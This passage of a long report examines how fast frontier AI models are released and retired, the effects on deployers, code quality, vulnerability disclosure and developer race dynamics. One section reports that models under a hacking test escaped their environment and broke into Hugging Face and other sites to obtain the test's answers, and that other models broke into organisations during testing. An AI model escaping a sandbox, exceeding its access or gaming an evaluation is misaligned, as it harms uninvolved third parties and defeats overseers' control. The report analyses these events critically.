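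The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) estimates that a leading model now stays ahead for about 41 days. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months.

A release forces nobody to do anything. A retirement does, because software that still calls the old model stops working.

| Model version | Version date | Notice | Switched off | Length of notice |
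|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

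Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less, but it gave GPT-4o users only three months and listed no reason. A customer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Fine-tuned versions are retired with the original model, so a firm can also lose its own training work. OpenAI will stop hosting Whisper in February 2027, but downloaded copies will keep working, with the same faults as before.

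### What a replacement asks of a deployer

Published scores don't help much when a hospital has to choose a replacement for the model behind its clinical notes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings of leading models, based on people's votes between pairs of answers, on a scale like the one used for chess players. In March 2026, only 22 points separated Anthropic in first place from OpenAI in fourth. By the chess formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. The report's co-chairs add that independent tests don't always confirm the results developers report.

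So the hospital has to run its own tests. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost. OpenAI's tool for such tests was due to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who used it had to move their tests as well. Minor technical changes can also stop an application from working. Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects any request that sets the "temperature", a control that many programmers had used to make answers less random.

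Rare faults take the most work to detect. If the old model invents a sentence in 1% of notes and the new one does so in 2%, the hospital needs about 2,300 notes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes a note, checking the new model's notes would take one person nearly five weeks. That only just fits within Anthropic's 60 days, and on average Anthropic would release another model before the work was finished.

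Software that diagnoses disease also has to satisfy a regulator. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must apply to the Food and Drug Administration again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the agency approve a plan for future changes in advance. This helps a company that retrains its own algorithm on new scans more than one that switches to another company's model, because when the company wrote its plan, nobody could have described how that model would behave.

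Staff then have to learn how the new model behaves. A nurse may know from experience that the old tool confuses similar drug names, and so checks those first, but the new tool may make different mistakes. Anthropic publishes advice for people adjusting to the way a new model responds, and tells them that it has retired most models about a year after release.

Firms that sit between AI developers and end users pass the work of replacing retired models on to their customers. Make, a company whose customers automate office tasks, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that anything using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. It suggested replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic may retire Sonnet 4.6 as early as February 2027, so a customer who took the advice could have to switch again eight months later.

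### Are buyers tired of it?

Most reports of weary buyers are anecdotal. In Axios's *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), several business leaders said their technology departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model. A programmer in Bengaluru said in Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* that he used to plan around five engineers for six months, and that two model releases later one or two people might do the same work.

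Usage data suggests that at least some firms are keen to switch models. Figures from Vercel, which runs a service connecting applications to many different models, put a model's "half-life" at about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four of the teams using it have moved to another, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*. But Clubic notes that Vercel's customers pay for a service whose main attraction is easy switching. A hospital with a validated tool is a very different customer. Users also don't always seek the best model. Tunguz found that 84% of the text on OpenRouter, a similar service, went through models below the state of the art.

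The best evidence of fatigue concerns programmers. Atlassian, which sells software to them, surveyed 1,155 developers and 405 managers in 2026. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 49% of the developers spent four or more hours a week managing AI tools, and 41% sometimes used AI more than they needed to because they felt that others expected it. The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. These are people's own estimates, and rising expectations may account for some of the fall. The four hours also include every kind of upkeep, not just adjusting to new models. The survey is therefore weak evidence that changing models are wearing out hospitals and banks, though that is plausible.

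### What AI-written code does to other firms' software

Other organisations have also adopted AI developers' newest habit, having AI write most of the code. The early evidence on whether this saves time is now out of date. In the first half of 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers were allowed to use AI for, and those tasks took 19% longer than the rest.

METR (2026) began a second experiment that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were now 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers were 4% faster, though both results are compatible with no change. METR thinks the real gain is larger, because the people who benefit most from AI had started to avoid the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants also chose not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

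AI coding tools can speed up software development briefly but leave projects with worse code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. There were signs that the messier code then slowed the projects down.

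Most of those projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so the tools were several generations behind today's. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers into the period of agents that work unattended. They compared each one with a similar programmer in the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 so many programmers used AI that current non-users made a poor comparison. Using all the generations of tools together raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a programmer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

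Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when to release it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. With code C and human effort H given equal weight, which is a simplification, output at one stage of the work would be:

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. To raise output further, a firm has to speed up the review or do without it.

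Some firms seem to be skipping code review. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, analysed two years of data from about 22,000 developers and found that code changes merged without review rose by 31.3%, according to Entrepreneur. The chance that a merged change caused an incident more than tripled.

DORA's surveys also link AI to less stable software. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found slower delivery and a 7.2% decline in stability alongside AI adoption, perhaps because AI encourages people to release bigger changes. According to TechTarget, the slowdown had disappeared by 2025 but the instability had not. The 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 people (*Beyond Code Generation*, 2026). In *DORA 2025* (2025), DORA's Nathen Harvey describes AI as improving throughput "often at the cost of stability". Established engineering practices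 still seem to help. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026), a summary of the 2025 findings, lists small batches, frequent commits and reliable ways to undo a change as the main protection.

Few teams may be producing much more than before. CircleCI, which runs automated tests for other companies, reported a 59% rise in the average team's output, but daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* notes that almost all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams.

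The most alarming survey provides the weakest evidence. New Relic, which sells software for detecting failures, commissioned a poll of 200 American technology managers. According to Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review*, 94% thought AI's code looked better than people's at review, but 78% had seen more incidents after releasing it, and 82% had had at least one failure tied to it in six months. Two-thirds of the managers said AI wrote or heavily revised more than half of their code. With that much AI code, most failures will involve it even if it is no worse than people's code.

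Individual outages are even harder to attribute. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed, and more than 22,000 users reported problems. Fortune (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal Amazon document about a run of incidents. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and the later one didn't. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal guide. According to GeekWire, Amazon had also blamed a December 2025 disruption to its cloud service on a user who set access controls incorrectly, not on the AI coding tool involved.

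Amazon has a reason to make this distinction because it sells AI coding tools, but an agent that passes on stale advice has contributed to the outage whether or not it wrote the code. Conventional software fails too. Microsoft's email service was down for most of 13 November 2026, and *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) traces the failure to a bug in a repair released in July. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

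The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, and the short-lived gain that He and colleagues found probably is too. The evidence on quality is less settled. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads, and the newer figures on incidents come from companies that sell remedies for such incidents.

### Speed as government policy

The US Defense Department has made keeping up with the AI industry's pace a requirement. In the strategy that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to get the latest models into use "within 30 days of public release". The department is to treat a supplier's ability to meet this deadline as a primary criterion in future purchases. Hegseth also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and he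 listed testing and certification as possible barriers.

The strategy is unusually open about the trade-off between speed and safety. Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning model behaviour that doesn't fully match what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. If an enemy gains a decisive advantage from better AI, waiting could lead to deaths. But the comparison must depend on the task, since imperfect alignment could mean a clumsy summary of a supply report or a wrongly chosen target.

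Thirty days is also very little time to find faults. The hospital in the earlier example needed nearly five weeks to detect a doubling in one rare fault. Military systems can fail in many more ways than a note-taking tool, though the department can employ far more testers. A critic in Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology rather than by how reliable the technology is. This criticism is largely fair, but Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact".

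The strategy is rare evidence of an organisation deliberately imitating AI developers. Hegseth credited the success of America's AI industry to competition between small teams and wrote that "We must bring this model into the Department". He wanted feedback "within days not years" and described failure as something that speeds up learning. This is close to the thinking behind continuous delivery, except that the strategy treats testing as a possible obstacle, while continuous delivery relies on it to make speed safe.

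In September 2023 the US Space Force, part of the same department, took the opposite course and told its staff to stop using web-based generative AI tools on government systems until its technology office had approved them. Its chief technology officer, Lisa Costa, expected the technology to transform the service's work but was worried about data security. Critics said the pause would leave the service behind. In June 2024 the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, launched an experimental chatbot on its own network. Staff had therefore waited less than nine months for a basic tool, but nobody has published a measure of what the Space Force lost or avoided in that time.

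### The case for speed

Frequent releases make AI cheaper. Tunguz estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls roughly tenfold a year. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* reports that the average price on Vercel's service fell by 23.2% in one month, its third monthly fall in a row, partly because customers moved to cheap downloadable models. Small organisations, such as town councils and rural clinics, probably gain most from lower prices. A developer that releases often can also fix faults sooner, including security flaws.

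Delay also harms people, although the harm is harder to see. Suppose a hospital writes 100,000 notes a month with a model that invents a sentence in 1% of them. A new model has a 90% chance of lowering that rate to 0.5% and a 10% chance of raising it to 5%. The hospital can switch immediately, or it can keep the old model while it tests the new one and reject the new one if it is worse.

| What the hospital does | Expected faulty notes in a year |
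|---|---|
| Keeps the old model | 12,000 |
| Switches at once, and nobody notices if the new model is worse | 11,400 |
| Tests for three months, then decides | 7,950 |
| Tests for one month, then decides | 7,050 |
| Switches at once, and goes back after a month if the new model is worse | 7,000 |

With these invented figures, two extra months of testing lead to 900 more faulty notes, because the hospital keeps using the worse model during that time. Switching immediately works as well as testing for a month only if staff notice a bad model within that month and can go back to the old one. Nabla's tool had erased the recordings that would have let anyone notice a bad model, and a developer may retire the old model before the hospital can go back to it.

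## How do developers' tests and releases affect the security of other companies?

When a company is slow to repair a security flaw, attackers may find the flaw first. A hospital that is slow to replace a faulty note-taking tool gets more faulty notes but doesn't face this added risk. Software companies worked out rules for handling security flaws long before AI developers needed them, but AI models now find flaws by the thousand, which is straining those rules.

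### The 90-day deadline

Under *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, usually after a fixed time. This gives the maker time to write a repair, or patch, before most attackers know about the flaw. Without a time limit, the maker would have less reason to hurry, since much of the harm from an attack falls on its customers.

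Google did a lot to make 90 days the usual limit. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. After 90 days, the team published the details of a flaw whether or not a patch was ready. It did this to Microsoft in January 2015 and to Apple less than two weeks later, according to *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015). Publishing the details can help attackers, but Google (2015) argued that the most capable attackers often know about a flaw already because attackers invest far more than defenders in finding flaws. In February 2015, Google extended the 90-day rule to the whole company.

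Software makers got faster at fixing flaws. When Project Zero started, some repairs took more than six months, according to Willis (2020). Schoen (2022) reports that makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws the team sent them between 2019 and 2021, and that the average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Project Zero's deadline may not be the only cause, because software companies were also learning to release updates more often in those years. Among makers facing the same deadline, Linux, Mozilla and Google were the quickest and Oracle, Microsoft and Samsung the slowest, according to Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google*.

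A patch protects only the customers who install it, so Google Project Zero (2019) now waits 30 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw. In July 2025 it also began a trial in which it names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, without giving details (Willis, 2025). Anthropic copied the software industry's approach. Its policy allows 90 days before publication, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

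### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public but gave access to organisations that could use it to repair their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Partners at the launch on 7 April included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). The programme began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

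Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many other organisations rely on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, because one repair by Microsoft also protects hospitals outside Glasswing that use its software.

In the first month, partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read and reuse the code of these projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for serious flaws in open-source software as of 22 May:

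| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Anthropic expected many more patches because most of the 90-day periods had not yet ended.

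VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of every severity, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed by November. The 217 can't include partners' repairs to their own products, since Mozilla alone made more than that. It may also miss patches that maintainers released without an announcement. In May, Anthropic had yet to tell maintainers about most of what it had found. If that was still true in November, some findings were unfixed because Anthropic hadn't reported them to the volunteers who maintain the software.

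### What volunteers had to absorb

Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair theirs. Anthropic reports that an ordinary public model helped patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a tool for business customers. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign an engineer to it, while a volunteer who gets a report from a stranger has to check whether it is right and then write the patch in spare time.

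Some reports are wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates, nearly eight times the number of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the same researcher's criticism that the programme had moved the work of checking onto maintainers. Anthropic hired six security firms to do some of this checking before it sent reports, but some maintainers still asked it to slow down.

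The flood of reports also undermines the 90-day rule, which worked best when flaws were hard to find. If a project's only maintainer receives 60 valid reports at once and each patch takes two weeks, the average Anthropic gives for serious flaws, a maintainer working on one at a time will have finished six by the deadline. The finder must then either publish the other 54, which puts every user at risk, or give up the deadline.

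Some volunteers stopped handling security reports for a while. The OpenJS Foundation, which handles them for many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October, following an example that curl had set in the summer. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that no emergency came up. The foundation still published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total, even though it was closed for the second half of the month. Anthropic can't be the main cause of the wider surge in reported flaws, because VulnCheck attributes only about 0.5% of the year's published flaws to it. Other people also run AI tools, and maintainers complain that many of them send low-quality reports.

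### Banks and others waiting for patches

JPMorganChase was in Glasswing from the first day. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. A small bank outside the programme depends mostly on its suppliers' patches, which now arrive in larger batches. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

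Anthropic advised organisations to test and install patches more quickly. Rushing can let a faulty update through, and the CrowdStrike outage began with an update that nobody had tried on test machines. Waiting is also dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that the patch fixes. A bank can reduce both risks by installing a patch on a few machines first and on the rest soon afterwards, but this takes staff and spare equipment that a rural clinic may not have.

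Countries without a partner still get the patches for Windows and Firefox, but probably nobody used Mythos Preview to check the software that their tax offices or power companies wrote for themselves. Access could also end, as it did for a later model, Mythos 5, after the US government's June order.

### The test that reached Hugging Face

Frontier developers test how well their models can hack because their safety frameworks call for it. In July 2026 OpenAI was running such a test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full hacking ability. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

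The models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials, and also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they altered its public models and datasets. Outside researchers later traced what appeared to be a separate group of OpenAI agents to at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026).

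Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed the break-ins, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing time on its own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, values that time at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its research budget. Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for security research. According to Jacobs,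 in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July.

Developers' safeguards then hindered the clean-up. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own machines. OpenAI's programme gives vetted defenders wider access, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards, and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

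So two practices that developers adopted for safety, testing for dangerous abilities and filtering requests, harmed a company that had no part in the test. This is a reason to run the tests more securely rather than stop them, because without them developers would release models without knowing what the models can do.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some work on models that could run code or reach the internet, isolated its test systems more strictly and slowed testing. In mid-August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, was still on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Work on Astra, a forthcoming model, was also on hold until it could meet the new security rules. OpenAI also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying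 behaviour. Delangue wondered why any frontier developer would not already have been watching its agents' logs.

It is less clear what developers owe the people their models affect. Coordinated disclosure is a procedure for handling flaws found in other people's software, but developers had no comparable rule for intrusions by their own models. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had been posting on a German wiki, and critics faulted the company for not disclosing it. OpenAI has promised to bring together other developers, government institutes and independent testers to agree on safer practices for high-risk tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*.

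### Proofs for 123 libraries

The same skills can rule out whole classes of flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a firm that specialises in checking software mathematically, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that other programs reuse.

Ordinary testing can't try every possible input. A program that reads just 16 bytes has 2^128 of them, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to finish. A proof can cover them all. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned software libraries' existing tests into precise mathematical statements, then wrote proofs that the code would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs in the process. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input.

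The guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, a chip design, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A hospital that runs the same library on an ordinary Intel server benefits from any bug fixes but doesn't get the guarantee. Somebody also has to state what a program should do before anyone can prove that it does it, and Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in use. But volunteers have less work to do when they receive a proof than when they receive a bug report, because a computer can check the proof, and a proof doesn't give attackers a flaw to exploit.

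### A head start or a lasting lead?

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, partly through previously unknown flaws, about 14 weeks after Glasswing began. This suggests that Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted little longer than one 90-day disclosure period. The break-in doesn't mean criminals had such models by July, because OpenAI had turned off the filters and never intended to release the prototype.

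In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic would not release its detailed data. His objection about the data is fair, but his denial that Mythos had a lead is hard to reconcile with tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

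Staged release therefore gave defenders a head start, and its value depended on how quickly they could make repairs. Mozilla used a few months to repair flaws, but most volunteer projects couldn't make good use of that time. VulnCheck knows of only two of Anthropic's 442 published flaws that attackers have used. That is reassuring, but the true number may be higher because attackers don't disclose which flaws they use.

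Defenders may have a lasting advantage in knowing what their code is meant to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs, each breaking a rule the program was supposed to follow. Given only the code, Mythos 5 found 11 of them with the best method. When the researchers also told it the rule, it found all 21 with one method and 20 with another. A program's developers know many of its rules, which an attacker has to infer. The experiment exaggerates this advantage, because a maintainer looking for an unknown bug doesn't know which rule it breaks. Newer models also need less help, and Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs from the code alone.

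Finding a flaw doesn't help until somebody writes and installs the patch. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed. There is little sign of that shift in open-source software yet. Between September and early November, Anthropic's public list grew by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

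## Who bears the risk when developers race, and what would slow them?

Volunteers can't repair software as fast as new AI models find its flaws, and many of the people who build the models want more time too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The count soon reached 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

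Most of the people exposed to this competition have no part in it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. On average, they put the chance that a race between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6%, assuming nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the estimate covers economic disasters as well as mass deaths.

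### Why no developer slows down alone

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of a race between AI developers, in which the value of finishing first can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the speed of three competing developers with the speed they would choose under a rule that bound them all.

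Gan's model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of new models and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of three developers decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance that a developer loses control of an AI system. If any of them does, all three are ruined. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it. A developer a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are tied.

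In the model, a month's delay removes some danger but costs a developer income and ground. A racing developer accepts the delay only if the danger removed is at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting for income, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds. Gan uses three developers, r = 0.25%, π = ½ and κ = 7.5%:

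3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × ½ = 8.25%

Each developer bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so what it loses by waiting counts three times. Under a common rule, no developer falls behind the others and together they count all the danger, so the threshold is only 0.25%. If a month's delay removed 2 percentage points of danger, all three would want everyone to delay, but none would delay alone.

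| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three developers adopted the slowest pace alone, its rivals would still devote 35% of their computing power to research, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would achieve.

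The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because it doesn't limit any developer's speed. Suppose its audits persuaded every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The developers would feel safer going faster and would raise research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 53.6%, but a common rule would lower it to 4.1% with the same share devoted to safety.

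Gan finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every developer immediately published whatever made its models more capable, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's model also leaves out deliberate misuse, which openness could make easier.

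### What the figures depend on

The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how much difference a rule would make if the risk and takeoff figures were right, but it doesn't predict either figure.

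Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%, and developers spend 0.72% of their computing power on research. Gan doesn't report the length of takeoff in this case, but it follows from the paper's formula, where x is the share spent on research:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x))

For x = 0.0072, takeoff lasts about 48 months, and a common rule still makes a large difference to risk. The contest for the prize accounts for an average of 44% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule across two ways of calculating its share, compared with 65% in the main case. The rest comes from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

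Under the 69-month rule, developers would nearly stop research. According to the formula, they would cut the share of computing power they use for it more than 800-fold, but takeoff would take less than four times as long, because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months. No leading developer has proposed anything like this.

In the model, delay helps only because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. If they learned nothing, slower progress would prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. The common rule is the one that is best for the developers' own finances. It ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a reason to go slower still, and what customers lose by waiting for better models, which is a reason to go faster.

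Some developers have slowed down on their own, at least briefly. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Gan's model, developers choose one pace for the whole takeoff, so it can't represent short pauses like these.

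### When success makes danger look normal

Gan's developers understand the danger and race anyway, but *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation can take growing risks while its staff believe they are being careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" while studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. People break a safety rule, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the violation seems normal. Deadline pressure speeds this up, as do departments that don't pass on warnings and regulators who come to trust the company they oversee.

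Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. NASA by then expected anyone urging caution to prove that a launch was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

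Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. Even if each mission had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of completing all 24 safely would have been about 38% (0.96^24), so the record was weak evidence of safety. A run of uneventful AI releases is even weaker evidence, because each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the effect of competition more directly. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified its old 737 because that was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Boeing gradually gave this software more power and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled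 some of the agency's engineers. Faulty sensor readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019.

Boeing is a better comparison for AI than the shuttle is. Like Boeing, AI developers face a close rival, and they mostly set their own safety thresholds, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold is the kind of evidence Barkett and colleagues are looking for. But AI has no mature standard for developers to drift from, whereas Boeing's staff worked within a long-established certification system.

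The shuttle comparison is weaker because engineers could inspect a damaged seal, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. NASA kept flying with damaged seals, but OpenAI stopped some of its work after its models broke into Hugging Face. That difference counts against the theory, though the break-in was so public that OpenAI could hardly have treated it as normal. Developers might still get used to smaller problems.

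Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, so their cases can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid disaster. They propose testing the theory on the developers' published policies. A company that is learning should change its policy when it gets new safety information, while one that is drifting should loosen its policy when rivals advance. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause gives a mixed result, because the company cited both its competitors and inconclusive safety tests.

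The theory also suggests a remedy other than a speed limit. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to stop a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for launching it. A developer would have to show that a model was safe before each wider stage of release, instead of going ahead unless somebody proved it dangerous. This could catch warnings that a speed limit would miss, but a company that did it alone would still risk losing customers to rivals.

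### Why drug makers don't race in the same way

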